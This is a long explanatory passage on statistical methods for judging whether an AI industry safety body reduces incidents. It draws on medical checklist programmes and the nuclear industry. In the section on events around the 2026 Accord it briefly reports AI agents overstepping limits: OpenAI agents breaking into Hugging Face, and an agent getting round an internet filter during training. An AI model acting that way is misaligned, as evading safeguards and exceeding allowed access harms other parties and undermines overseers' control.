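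But this correction fails if the safety body speeds up reporting, because it assumes that the share of incidents reported within six months stays the same. Suppose the true number of incidents falls by 20%, from 50 to 40, and new rules lead to 90% of them being reported within six months. The database would then contain 36 incidents. An analyst who still divides by the old share, 0.6, would get 60 and report a 20% rise.

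A safer procedure is to file each incident under the date it happened and allow the same amount of time for reports to arrive for every period, for instance by counting the incidents in the database twelve months after the period ends. By then, most incidents that will ever come to light should have done so, under both the old reporting habits and the new. If the Standards Authority does open early in 2027, nobody could calculate its members' incident rate for that year this way before the end of 2028.

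## Why is a fall in incidents after a body starts not proof that it worked?

The easiest way to estimate the body's effect is to compare its members' incident rate in the year before it started with the rate in the year after, and credit the body with the difference. This before-and-after comparison works only if the rate would have stayed the same without the body.

Suppose members' incident rate has fallen by 3% a month for years because engineers keep fixing problems. Each year's average is 0.97¹² ≈ 0.69 times the previous year's. If a body starts during this decline and does nothing, the average in its first year will still be about 31% lower than in the year before.

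### Projecting the earlier trend

An interrupted time series can account for a steady decline like this one. The analyst collects the incident rate for many months before and after the start, fits a trend to the earlier months, extends it forward, and measures how far the later rates depart from it. *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015) calls this arguably the "next best" method when a randomised trial isn't possible.

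Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) wrote a widely used tutorial on the method, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*. Adapted to incident counts with a measure of exposure, their equation becomes

log(expected incidents in month t) = log(exposure in month t) + β₀ + β₁t + β₂Xₜ + β₃(t − T₀)Xₜ.

Here t is the number of months since the data began, and T₀ is the month the body started. Xₜ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The exposure term has no coefficient, so doubling the agent-hours doubles the expected number of incidents, and the other terms describe the number of incidents per agent-hour.

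- β₀ is the logarithm of the rate at the start of the data.
- β₁ is the background trend. If the rate falls by 3% a month, e^β₁ is 0.97.
- β₂ is the change in level, a jump or drop in the month the body starts. A β₂ of −0.22 means that the rate drops at once to e^−0.22 ≈ 0.80 of its projected value.
- β₃ is the change in slope. A β₃ of −0.01 means that the rate then falls about one percentage point a month faster than it used to.

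With both changes, the rate after twelve months would be e^(−0.22 − 0.12) ≈ 0.71 times the projected rate, or 29% below it. For the body that did nothing, β₂ and β₃ are both zero, so the method correctly shows no effect.

The equation uses (t − T₀) so that β₂ measures the gap between the old and new trend lines at T₀. With plain t, β₂ would measure the gap at month zero, which may be years before anyone proposed the body. Lopez Bernal and colleagues published a correction to their tutorial in 2020 because its equation could lead readers to misinterpret the terms.

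According to the tutorial, analysts should also decide which kind of change they expect before they look at the data, an essential step that is often omitted. If an AI body got every member to cut its test agents off from the internet on the same day, the effect should appear in β₂. If members slowly exchanged jailbreaks, any effect should appear in β₃. An analyst who looks at the data first can usually find some change in the trend and an explanation that fits it.

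The projection assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the body. This can be wrong, as can the assumption that the rate would have stayed the same.

### The hospitals that improved before they joined

Medicine has the best-documented example of a background trend that looked like success. A central venous catheter is a tube in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In October 2003 the Keystone project invited every Michigan hospital with an adult intensive-care unit to join a campaign against the bloodstream infections this causes. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) reported the results in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*.

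The project promoted five practices that official guidelines already recommended: washing hands, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing unneeded catheters. Units used a checklist, and except in emergencies, staff stopped any colleague who skipped a step. Team leaders joined a conference call every other week and met twice a year. Keystone was therefore more like a joint safety body than like a new drug.

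The catheter-day, meaning one patient with a catheter for one day, was a good measure of exposure. Across 103 units and 375,757 catheter-days, the mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days before the project to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The estimated fall was 66% in a statistical model that allowed for hospital size and teaching status.

But Pronovost and colleagues had no comparison group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no data from before they started. Among the 53 units with continuous records, the fall by the end was even larger, at 85%. The researchers acknowledged that the design weakened any causal claim. They defended it by noting that units had started at different times and that nobody had seen such large falls outside Michigan in those years. They had not collected infection rates from the Michigan units that did not take part.

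England then tried to repeat the result. The National Patient Safety Agency ran Matching Michigan from April 2009 to March 2011, and 215 of the country's 223 intensive-care units sent in data. Units joined in four successive groups. Each group collected data for some months before its training, so evaluators could see what happened in units that had not yet been trained.

Bion, Richardson and colleagues found in *'Matching Michigan'* that the infection rate in England's adult units fell by 60% over 20 months, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.48 in all groups combined. That was close to Michigan's rate of 1.4. A before-and-after comparison would have shown only this fall.

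However, the rate did not fall any faster after the training. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that infections fell just as quickly in the groups still waiting to join, and among patients who caught them before reaching intensive care, in places the programme didn't target. In the equation, β₁ was steeply negative and the training added nothing visible to it. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend across the health service.

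That trend had causes other than the programme. The English health department had promoted much the same practices since 2007, and hospitals had been required to report one dangerous kind of bloodstream infection since 2001. Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing intensive-care units. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one transformed its practice because of the programme, five increased work they were already doing, and 11 changed little.

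Infections may also have appeared to fall because doctors tested for them less. Doctors find these infections by taking blood cultures, so a unit that takes fewer cultures finds fewer infections. Chopra and Shojania, in *Recipes for checklists and bundles*, suggest that doctors who believe they have dealt with a complication will suspect it less often and so test for it less. They thought a change in measurement was at least as plausible as a real national trend. If they are right, part of the fall in England occurred because infections became less likely to be reported, and waiting units would have shown that fall as well. Hospitals varied widely in how often they took cultures. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes the national surveillance system that followed, which was meant to standardise the records.

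The Michigan programme may still have reduced infections. Marsteller, Sexton, Hsu and colleagues (2012) tested it in *A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line-associated bloodstream infections*. They randomly assigned 35 American hospitals to start the programme in March or October 2007. In the last quarter of 2007, the early starters had 1.33 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, down from 4.48, and the late starters had 2.16, down from 2.71. After adjustment, the early group's rate was 81% lower than the late group's, with a margin of error from 43% to 94%. The size of that estimate depends a good deal on the adjustment, because the early group happened to start from a higher rate. Without adjustment, its final rate was only 38% lower.

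Nearly the same programme therefore probably prevented many infections in one set of hospitals but few, if any, in the English hospitals, which had already heard the advice. A joint safety body whose members write down what they already do is in the same position as the English hospitals. Its members' incident rate may fall sharply even if the body prevents few or no incidents.

### A billion dollars and no comparison group

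The American government repeated the experiment on a larger scale but learned less from it. In 2011 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public health insurance schemes, launched the Partnership for Patients. It paid 26 organisations, called Hospital Engagement Networks, to spread safer practices among more than 3,700 hospitals. The programme cost close to $1 billion.

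In February 2013 CMS announced that early elective deliveries, which are births induced ahead of time without a medical reason, had fallen by 48% at 681 of the hospitals. It also announced that the national share of patients who had to return to hospital had dropped from 19% to 17.8%. Peter Pronovost, who had led the Michigan study, and Ashish Jha attacked these claims in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2014. PNHP's *CMMI blows a billion dollars on a flawed study* reprints their article. (PNHP is a doctors' group that campaigns for a single public insurer, so it had its own reasons to enjoy it.)

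CMS compared one point before the programme with one point after. It did not include hospitals outside the networks or fix the two periods in advance, and each network chose its own measures. Pronovost and Jha said that CMS could have taken repeated measurements in hospitals inside and outside the networks at little extra cost, or chosen at random which hospitals started first.

Conway, Wagner and colleagues replied in November 2014, under the same title as the article, *Did Hospital Engagement Networks Actually Improve Care?* They said first that the programme did have an independent evaluation, and that the first report was already public. This was true but did little to help their case, because the evaluators had said in their July 2014 progress report, which PNHP also quotes, that they could not yet separate the networks' share of the improvement from the effects of payment rules and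 other safety work.

A fuller evaluation a year later, *Project Evaluation Activity in Support of Partnership for Patients* (Fornango, Tignini and colleagues, 2015), compared hospitals in the networks with the 28% or so that had not signed up. The most common result was that both groups improved, with no detectable difference between them. The national fall was therefore no evidence that the networks worked, though they may still have achieved something, since they had opened many of their events to hospitals outside.

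CMS nevertheless advertises the national fall. On its *Partnership for Patients* page, it credits the effort with 2.1 million fewer harms, 87,000 lives saved and nearly $20 billion in savings between 2010 and 2014. It gives these figures in a paragraph about contracts it awarded later, in September 2015.

### Why bad years tend to be followed by better ones

A rate can also fall after a body starts even when there is no background trend. Companies tend to set up a safety body after a run of disasters, which is usually due partly to bad luck. Their luck will probably be closer to average afterwards, which would lower the rate even if the body had no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

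An industry whose underlying risk never changes might average 10 incidents a quarter. If the incidents are independent, chance alone will make the count vary, mostly between about 5 and 15. Company heads might tolerate up to 15 incidents a quarter and found a joint safety body as soon as there are 16 or more. A count that high occurs in about one quarter in twenty, or once every five years.

Quarters that prompt the founding of a safety body average about 17 incidents. The quarters that follow average 10, which is the usual level. A new body can therefore expect incidents to fall by about 40% in its first three months even if it does nothing.

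An interrupted time series doesn't correct this, and it can make the mistake look more scientific. Suppose there were 10 incidents in each of the first seven quarters before the founding and 17 in the eighth. That last point makes a straight line fitted to the eight quarters slope upward, so it projects 13.5 incidents for the ninth. If that quarter has the usual 10, the body seems to have prevented 3.5 incidents, or 26%. If incidents stay at 10, the projection reaches 15.25 by the twelfth quarter and the spurious benefit grows to 34%.

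Leaving the quarter that prompted the founding out of the baseline corrects for this. It overcorrects slightly, because the remaining quarters are selected for not having caused alarm. In this example they average 9.6 incidents, not 10. The error makes the body look slightly less effective, which is safer than the reverse if its supporters are doing the calculation.

Leaving out a bad quarter is wrong if its cause would have lasted. If incidents jumped because companies had just given their agents access to the open internet, the next quarter would have been bad too without the body, and a return to 10 incidents would be an achievement. The evaluator can't tell from the count alone why the incidents happened, and has to find out.

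Safety work that companies do on their own initiative after a disaster changes the actual risk, unlike regression to the mean. But both can lower the incident count after a body starts, whether or not the body helped, and the two usually occur together.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

People most often hold up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as an example to AI companies. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities inspect each plant roughly every two years. INPO rates the plant and shares the rating with the industry's chief executives, but not the public. It also accredits training programmes and circulates reports of equipment failures and operators' mistakes.

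Meltdowns are too rare to judge the nuclear industry's safety by, so people use more frequent events, usually unplanned automatic shutdowns, in which a safety system stops the reactor because a measurement has gone outside its allowed range. A typical American reactor had several of these a year around 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Workers' radiation doses fell over the same period.

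Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for this. The utilities founded INPO because of one accident, not because of a year with unusually many shutdowns, and luck returns to normal at once, while shutdowns kept falling for more than a decade. (It is a better explanation for improvements at single plants. INPO gives extra attention to plants with bad ratings, and some of those will have had a bad year.)

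The main difficulty is that other changes in the same period could also have reduced unplanned shutdowns. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered changes to control rooms, emergency procedures and operator training, and stationed inspectors at every site. Dozens of new reactors also started up in the 1980s. New reactors tend to shut down more often until their operators fix the early faults, so the average number of shutdowns per reactor would have fallen anyway as those plants aged. Later, some states opened their electricity markets to competition, which made an unplanned shutdown more expensive for the owner.

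An interrupted time series can't separate INPO's effect from that of the regulator's orders, because the two came within months of each other. It would also have little data from before INPO, since the figures the industry usually quotes begin in 1980, when INPO already existed.

No controlled estimate of INPO's effect on safety seems to exist. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare them with. The fall in shutdowns therefore can't show how much INPO improved safety. INPO may well have done a great deal of good, since its inspections are more demanding than anything AI companies have agreed to and the people who run plants take its ratings seriously.

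### What else happened around the Accord

Both problems apply to the White House Accord of September 2026. It followed an alarming summer, and much else happened within a few months of the signing.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber-security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round an internet filter during training, and the company then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, September 2026).

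Developers released or announced new models in the same weeks. According to AFP, Reuters and 9to5Google, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Reuters also relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

| Date | Event | What it could do to the figures without the Accord |
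|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Makes the period before the Accord look worse than usual |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and testing | Cuts risky agent-hours before the signing |
| September | Three companies release or announce new flagship models | Raises use, and may raise or lower incidents per hour |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses more work and shelves a release | Cuts risky agent-hours on both sides of the signing |
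| 29 September | Six companies sign the Accord | |
| January 2027 | New York's and Illinois's laws take effect | Raises reporting, and may improve practice |

Dividing incidents by agent-hours does not fully correct for the pauses, because agent-hours differ in risk and the companies paused the work that worried them most. Suppose members run 9 million ordinary agent-hours with 2 incidents per million, and 1 million hours of risky training and testing with 22 per million. That makes 18 + 22 = 40 incidents in 10 million hours, or 4 per million. If the companies then stop all the risky work, 18 incidents in 9 million hours remain, so the rate halves to 2 per million even though no system has become safer.

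When the work resumes, the incident rate will go back up, and people could wrongly blame the Accord. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. If those safeguards work, they will lower the rate after the signing, and people could wrongly credit the Accord, even though OpenAI had promised them a few days before it was signed. An evaluator can avoid the first error by calculating separate rates for customers' use, testing and training. To avoid the second, the evaluator needs evidence about why OpenAI adopted each safeguard.

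The result could depend on which dates are compared. A "before" period of July to September 2026 contains the Hugging Face break-in and the August pauses, which push the baseline in opposite directions. January to June contains neither, but members were then running older models. The "after" period could start at the signing, at the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, or at the 31 January deadline for minimum standards. These options allow at least six comparisons, and someone who tries them all can publish the one they like. Pronovost and Jha's complaint about CMS applies here, so the evaluator has to fix the periods before seeing the figures.

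An interrupted time series can include a separate level and slope for each event if the events are far enough apart. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* does this for chickenpox in the Chinese city of Shengzhou, which introduced a second vaccine dose in July 2014 and pandemic restrictions in January 2020. Because these were five and a half years apart, the model could estimate a drop of 0.75 monthly cases per 100,000 people for the vaccine dose and 1.36 for the restrictions.

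The Accord's two deadlines fall on either side of the day that New York's law takes effect. Monthly data would contain only one month, January 2027, in which the law applied and the deadline for minimum standards had not yet passed. An evaluator could not separate the Accord's effect from the law's with one month of data, and would need to compare signatories with developers that are subject to the same law but never signed.

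## How does comparing members with outsiders isolate the effect, and what must be true?

New York's law will cover large developers whether or not they signed the White House Accord. If it leads all of them to report more incidents, the rise among companies that never signed shows roughly how much the signatories' figures would have risen anyway. An evaluator using difference-in-differences therefore subtracts the change among outsiders from the change among members over the same period. This removes the effect of laws and trends that change both groups equally, which would distort a before-and-after comparison. If anything else changes one group more than the other, the estimate will include it, and the body may look more or less effective than it is.

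### Deriving the formula

Call the members' incident rate M₀ before the body starts and M₁ afterwards, and call the outsiders' rates N₀ and N₁. An evaluator with good data can measure all four. Nobody can measure M₁*, the members' counterfactual rate. In these symbols, the effect on members is

effect = M₁ − M₁*.

Subtracting M₀ from both terms leaves the result unchanged:

effect = (M₁ − M₀) − (M₁* − M₀).

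The left-hand bracket is the change that members actually went through, which is known. The right-hand bracket is the background trend among members, which isn't. Parallel trends is the assumption that outsiders went through the same background trend:

M₁* − M₀ = N₁ − N₀.

Putting this into the previous line gives a formula that contains only measurable rates:

effect = (M₁ − M₀) − (N₁ − N₀).

*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) sets out the same result. The derivation uses the parallel trends assumption at only one step, so the error is easy to work out when the assumption is false. The estimate is off by (M₁* − M₀) − (N₁ − N₀), which is how much the gap between the two groups would have changed without the body. If members would have improved by 5 per million more than outsiders anyway, a body with no effect would appear to have prevented 5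 incidents per million.

Outside companies can serve as the comparison even if their incident rate is half the members', as long as both rates would have changed by the same amount without the joint body.

The formula also requires that the body influenced neither M₀ nor N₁. If it influenced M₀, the baseline already contains part of the effect. Economists call this first condition no anticipation, and *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) lists it alongside parallel trends. The body would influence N₁ if outsiders copied the members' new practices, or if attackers switched from members to outsiders.

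### Subtracting changes or comparing ratios

Here is an invented example, in incidents per million agent-hours:

| | Before | After | Change | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 30 | −10 | 0.75 |
| Outsiders | 20 | 16 | −4 | 0.80 |

The formula gives −10 − (−4) = −6. This assumes that without the body, the members' rate would have fallen from 40 to 36, the same drop of 4 as the outsiders had. The members' rate actually fell to 30, so if that is right, the body prevented 6 incidents per million agent-hours, or 17% of the expected 36.

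But the outsiders' rate also fell by a fifth. If the members' rate would have fallen by a fifth without the body, it would have gone from 40 to 32, and the body prevented only 2 incidents per million agent-hours. Dividing the members' ratio by the outsiders' gives the same answer: 0.75 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.94, a reduction of about 6%. Over 10 million agent-hours, the body prevented either 60 incidents or 20, depending on the assumption.

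Neither calculation contains a mistake. They make different guesses about M₁*, and a little algebra shows that the guesses agree only when

(M₀ − N₀) × (N₁ − N₀) = 0,

that is, when both groups started at the same rate or the outsiders' rate didn't change. Otherwise, if trends are parallel on one scale, they can't be parallel on the other.

Roth and Sant'Anna prove a more general result. Parallel trends would survive any transformation of the outcome that keeps its order, such as taking logarithms, in only three cases. Either treatment was as good as randomly assigned, or outcomes would have stayed the same over time without it, or the population is essentially a mix of a randomised part and an unchanging part. AI developers are not randomly assigned to a safety body, and their incident rates are unlikely to stay the same over time. An evaluator who assumes parallel trends therefore has to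 state which scale the assumption applies to and justify that choice.

Data can sometimes show that trends cannot be parallel on every scale. Roth and Sant'Anna tested this on American states that raised their minimum wage. If trends were parallel on every scale, one could work out how many people in those states would have earned each wage without the rise. With 2007 as the starting year, the calculation gave a negative number of people at wages of roughly $5 to $7 an hour, which is impossible, but with 2010 as the starting year there was no contradiction. The test needs far more observations than a handful of AI companies could supply, so anyone evaluating a safety body has to justify the choice of scale from knowledge of what drives incident rates.

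If a better training technique spreads through the industry and removes a fifth of the failures at every company that uses it, companies with more failures lose more of them, but the trends are parallel when measured as ratios. If a criminal group that attacked every company equally often per agent-hour shuts down, each company's rate falls by the same amount, and the trends are parallel when measured as differences. Most progress on models' own misbehaviour probably resembles the training technique, so ratios seem the better default. The evaluator should choose between ratios and differences before seeing the results, as with the dates in a before-and-after comparison.

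Ratios also avoid a problem that Causal Solutions' *Using Poisson Regression for Difference-in-Differences* points out in the subtraction formula, which can imply a negative number of events. If members had started at 3 incidents per million in the example, the formula would put their rate without the body at 3 − 4 = −1.

Incomplete reporting is another reason to prefer ratios. Suppose half of the members' incidents and a quarter of the outsiders' reach the record in both periods. The recorded rates then go from 20 to 15 for members and from 5 to 4 for outsiders. The ratios are still 0.75 and 0.80, so the estimate is still a 6% reduction. Subtraction now gives −4 instead of −6, even though the actual incident rates are the same.

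The comparison works only if members' probability of reporting an incident doesn't change relative to outsiders'. If the body's new rules raise that probability from 50% to 75% for members alone, the estimate becomes 0.94 × 1.5 ≈ 1.41, an apparent 41% increase in incidents even though the body reduced them. A law that raised reporting by the same proportion in both groups would not bias the estimate, because the comparison would cancel it out.

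### The regression for incident counts

With monthly counts from several companies, the evaluator can make the ratio comparison in a single equation:

log(expected incidents at company i in month t) = log(exposure of company i in month t) + αᵢ + γₜ + βDᵢₜ.

- The exposure term works as it did in the interrupted time series. Statisticians call it an offset.
- αᵢ is a separate constant for each company. It absorbs lasting differences, such as a risky line of business or a permanent habit of reporting little.
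- γₜ is a separate constant for each month. It absorbs anything that multiplies every company's rate by the same amount, such as a new attack technique that raises all the rates by 10%.
- Dᵢₜ is 1 if company i is a member and the body has started, and 0 otherwise.

β is the result, and e^β is the members' ratio divided by the outsiders' ratio, as Causal Solutions derives. In the example β is about −0.065, since e^−0.065 ≈ 0.94.

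The usual way to fit this equation is Poisson regression. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, compared methods for counts and other limited outcomes, and recommended a version called Poisson quasi-maximum likelihood for counts. The equation has to be right about the average count, but the counts don't have to follow a Poisson distribution. This helps because incidents often come in clusters. A medical statistics paper, *An Empirical Method for Analyzing Count Data* (2026), also estimates a ratio of event rates without assuming a distribution, but it assumes that each group's rate stays constant throughout the follow-up. That assumption suits a clinical trial better than a year of AI releases.

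Both approaches treat exposure as given, so they would hide a benefit if the body persuaded members to run fewer risky experiments, because the incident count and the offset would fall together. A second regression without the offset would estimate the effect on the number of incidents, but the estimate would also reflect any growth in agent-hours unrelated to the body.

Rare incidents also make the effect harder to estimate, because a company with no incidents in any month contributes nothing to the estimate of β. A very low αᵢ fully accounts for its record. An outsider that has never had a severe incident therefore can't help show what would have happened to members, even if its safety practices are excellent.

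Evaluators of severe incidents might therefore record only whether each company had at least one in a given quarter, and compare the shares of members and outsiders that did. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) warns that parallel trends generally fails for such bounded outcomes. If the share of outsiders with a severe incident falls from 30% to 10%, and the members' share started at 15%, parallel trends implies that the members' share would have fallen to −5% without the body. Regression to the mean can also look like an effect of the body if members joined after a bad quarter. The paper instead uses transitions between states. For an AI body, this would mean measuring how often outsiders that had an incident in one quarter had another in the next, and assuming that members in the same position would have had another just as often without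 the body.

Some evaluators will have samples of agent activity instead of full records. For example, an auditor who draws a new random sample of logs each month does not follow the same runs over time. *Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences with Repeated Cross Sections* (Wooldridge, 2026) extends Poisson and similar models to such data.

### What earlier trends can show

An evaluator can check whether the two groups' trends were parallel before the body started, though not whether they would have stayed parallel afterward without it. The usual tool is an event-study plot. The evaluator replaces the single β in the regression with a separate coefficient for each month before and after the start, then plots the coefficients in order. The last month before the start is the reference month, and its coefficient is set to zero. A coefficient of −0.1 ten months later means that the members' rate,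 relative to the outsiders', is about 10% below its level in the reference month.

If trends were parallel, the coefficients before the start should lie close to zero. If the body had an effect, the coefficients after the start should move away from zero. People find a plot more convincing when it jumps or bends near the start date, as Roth (2024) observes, because a steady divergence between the groups would produce a straight line.

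Researchers often test whether any coefficient before the start differs significantly from zero. If none does, they assume parallel trends. Roth examined how well this works in *Pre-test with Caution* (2022). He found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals and could use 12 of them. For each, he calculated how fast the groups would have to drift apart for the test to detect the drift half the time. In the worst case, a drift of that size produced a bias larger than the paper's reported effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

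Suppose, for example, that there is one coefficient before the start and one after, equally noisy, and that the body has no effect. A steady drift pushes the two coefficients equally far from zero, in opposite directions. If the test on the earlier coefficient misses the drift half the time, the later coefficient will look like a significant effect half the time. A 95% interval should make that mistake only 5% of the time.

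Relying on results that pass the test can increase the bias, because every coefficient is measured against the same reference month. Suppose members were slowly improving relative to outsiders before the body began, but happened to have a bad final month. That month hides the earlier improvement, so the data pass the test, and it also makes later months look better by comparison. The studies that pass therefore include too many in which chance exaggerated the effect. In some of Roth's simulations, the bias among them was more than twice the bias overall. A study of a safety body founded after a bad month could easily make this error.

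A longer history usually helps because it gives a difference in trends more time to emerge, according to Development Impact, a World Bank blog. But Roth notes that old data are little use when recent events decide who gets treated, and gives the example of a study of COVID-19 cases that checked for parallel trends before 2019. An evaluator would learn little about companies whose agents ran unattended for days in 2026 from incident rates in 2023, when most AI products were chatbots.

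Even if incident trends among members and outsiders were perfectly parallel before the body started, that doesn't show they would have stayed parallel without it. The guide to the did package, widely used software for these methods, notes that trends can be parallel beforehand and diverge afterwards, or differ beforehand and become parallel afterwards.

### Putting bounds on the answer

Evaluators who doubt that trends are exactly parallel can calculate how large the departure from parallel would have to be to overturn the result. Rambachan and Roth (2023) give a method for this in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*.

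One version assumes that any divergence after the start is at most k times the worst divergence seen before it. Suppose that in the four half-years before the body began, the members' rate exceeded the outsiders' by 21, 19, 22 and 20 incidents per million. Without any help from the body, this gap moved by 2, 3 and 2 from one half-year to the next. After the start it falls from 20 to 14, which is the −6 of the earlier example. Since the worst earlier movement was 3, the effect lies between

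−6 − 3k and −6 + 3k.

With k = 1, the body prevented somewhere between 3 and 9 incidents per million. With k = 2, the range runs from 0 to 12, and the evaluator can no longer rule out that it prevented none. Rambachan and Roth call this the breakdown value. (The real method also allows for chance variation in the rates, which makes the range wider.)

The bounds widen with time. If the gap is still 14 a year after the start, the groups have had two half-years to drift apart, so k = 1 allows a drift of 6 and the breakdown value is only 1. In an earlier version of the paper, *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends* (2019), Rambachan and Roth found this pattern in a study of French restaurants after a cut in value-added tax. The estimated rise in profits in the first year held under a wide range of assumptions, but the estimate for four years later was much more sensitive to them. This makes a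 safety body harder to evaluate, because the benefits of trust and shared standards would presumably take years to appear.

*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) shows that an evaluator could use the average earlier divergence instead of the worst. In the example, that would replace 3 with about 2.3 and raise the breakdown value to 2.6. The average is less sensitive to a single odd period, but if odd periods are common in the industry, one is a reasonable warning of more.

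Another version of the method suits groups whose gap was already changing at a steady pace. Suppose the gap had been 26, 24, 22 and 20. Continuing the line gives 18, so the fall to 14 implies an effect of −4. If the pace could have changed by up to 1 per half-year, the effect lies between −5 and −3. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) argues for reporting the single figure when the earlier trend is very regular, and for using Rambachan and Roth's bounds when a line fits badly.

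The software for the method, HonestDiD, comes with a real example. In 2014 some American states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and others didn't. The estimates concern how much this raised the share of low-income childless adults who had insurance:

| Largest divergence allowed, as a multiple of the worst before 2014 | Range for the effect in 2014, in percentage points |
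|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 to 6.7 |
| 1 | 1.7 to 7.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 to 8.0 |
| 2 | −0.1 to 8.8 |

The conclusion that the expansion raised coverage therefore survives until the divergence is nearly twice as bad as anything seen earlier. (For the version with a steady drift, the guide gives a breakdown value of 0.03 percentage points. The data record insurance as a share between 0 and 1, so it should be about 3 percentage points, which makes the result a hundred times sturdier than the guide suggests.)

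Few readers of that table would conclude that Medicaid expansion did nothing. An AI body is unlikely to get such a clear result, because the earlier periods would include the summer of 2026. If members and outsiders diverged widely in one of those months, even k = 1 will allow for another divergence just as large.

### When companies join at different dates

So far, we have assumed that every member joins on the same day, but companies might join the Standards Authority or the Paris Call one at a time. Keeping the same regression and switching Dᵢₜ to 1 when each company joins can then give a badly wrong estimate of the effect.

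In a hypothetical example, three companies' incident rates would all have stayed at 40 without the body. Membership lowers a company's rate by 2 in its first year and by 6 in its second, as engineers learn to use what others send them.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a member from year 2 | 40 | 38 | 34 |
| B, a member from year 3 | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| C, never a member | 40 | 40 | 40 |

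An evaluator who has data only on A and B and fits the ordinary linear version of the regression estimates an effect of exactly zero. This happens even though the trends are perfectly parallel, the data contain no noise, and the body lowered the rate in every year of membership.

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, explains how this happens. The regression estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods, and here there are two such comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, A joins and B doesn't, which gives the correct answer of −2. Between years 2 and 3, B joins and its rate falls by 2, and the regression uses A as the comparison because A's membership didn't change. But A's rate fell by 4 over the same period because of the body, so the comparison gives −2 − (−4) = +2, as if joining had raised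 B's rate. The two comparisons have equal weight, so they average to zero.

Adding company C improves the estimate to −2, which still falls short of the true average of (2 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 incidents per million prevented in each year of membership. The problem would disappear if the body lowered each member's rate by a constant amount from the first day. That seems the least likely pattern for an organisation that depends on trust between rivals.

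Callaway and Sant'Anna's *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018) presents a method that avoids the bad comparisons. It sorts companies into groups by the date they joined and estimates a separate effect for each group in each period. Each estimate is the change in the group's rate since just before it joined, minus the change among companies that hadn't yet joined. In the table, comparing A and B with C gives −2 and −6 for A and −2 for B, all correct. The evaluator then chooses how to average these estimates. Averaging by years of membership, for example, would show the benefit growing from 2 to 6.

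Callaway and Sant'Anna's method subtracts the change in outsiders' incidents from the change in members' incidents. For counts, *Simple approaches to nonlinear difference-in-differences with panel data* (Wooldridge, 2023) provides a counterpart that includes Poisson regression. It also estimates an effect for each joining group in each period, but it assumes that if members had not joined, their expected counts would have changed by the same ratio as outsiders' counts.

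An evaluator has to choose which companies to compare members with. Companies that never join may be unusual, and those that join later probably resemble members more. Matching Michigan used a comparison of the second kind, English hospitals still waiting for their training. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) distinguishes two assumptions that people often confuse. The weaker one requires parallel trends only after each group joins, and it allows only companies that never join as the comparison. The stronger one requires parallel trends across all groups and periods. If it is true, the evaluator can use every company that hasn't yet joined and get a more precise answer.

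Imprecise estimates would be a severe problem in studying an AI body, because a group of developers that joined at the same time might contain only one company. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used several of these methods to study open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, at different dates. It cautions that Callaway and Sant'Anna's method may give noisier estimates because many of the groups that adopted Cursor at the same time contained fewer than 100 projects.

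### Companies that change before they join

Companies can start preparing for a body such as the Standards Authority well before it opens. A company that expects to report its incidents under common rules from January has good reason to fix safety problems in the autumn, so part of the body's effect will already be in the baseline by the official start.

Suppose members' preparations lowered their rate from 44 to the 40 of the earlier example before the body formally began, while the outsiders' rate stayed at 20. Measured from the formal start, the effect is still −6. Measured from before the announcement, it is (30 − 44) − (16 − 20) = −10, so using the later baseline leaves out two fifths of the body's effect.

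The error can also run the other way. If members rushed risky tests through before the new rules applied, and this raised their rate to 44 in the last months, an evaluator who used those months as the baseline would estimate the effect as −10 instead of the correct −6.

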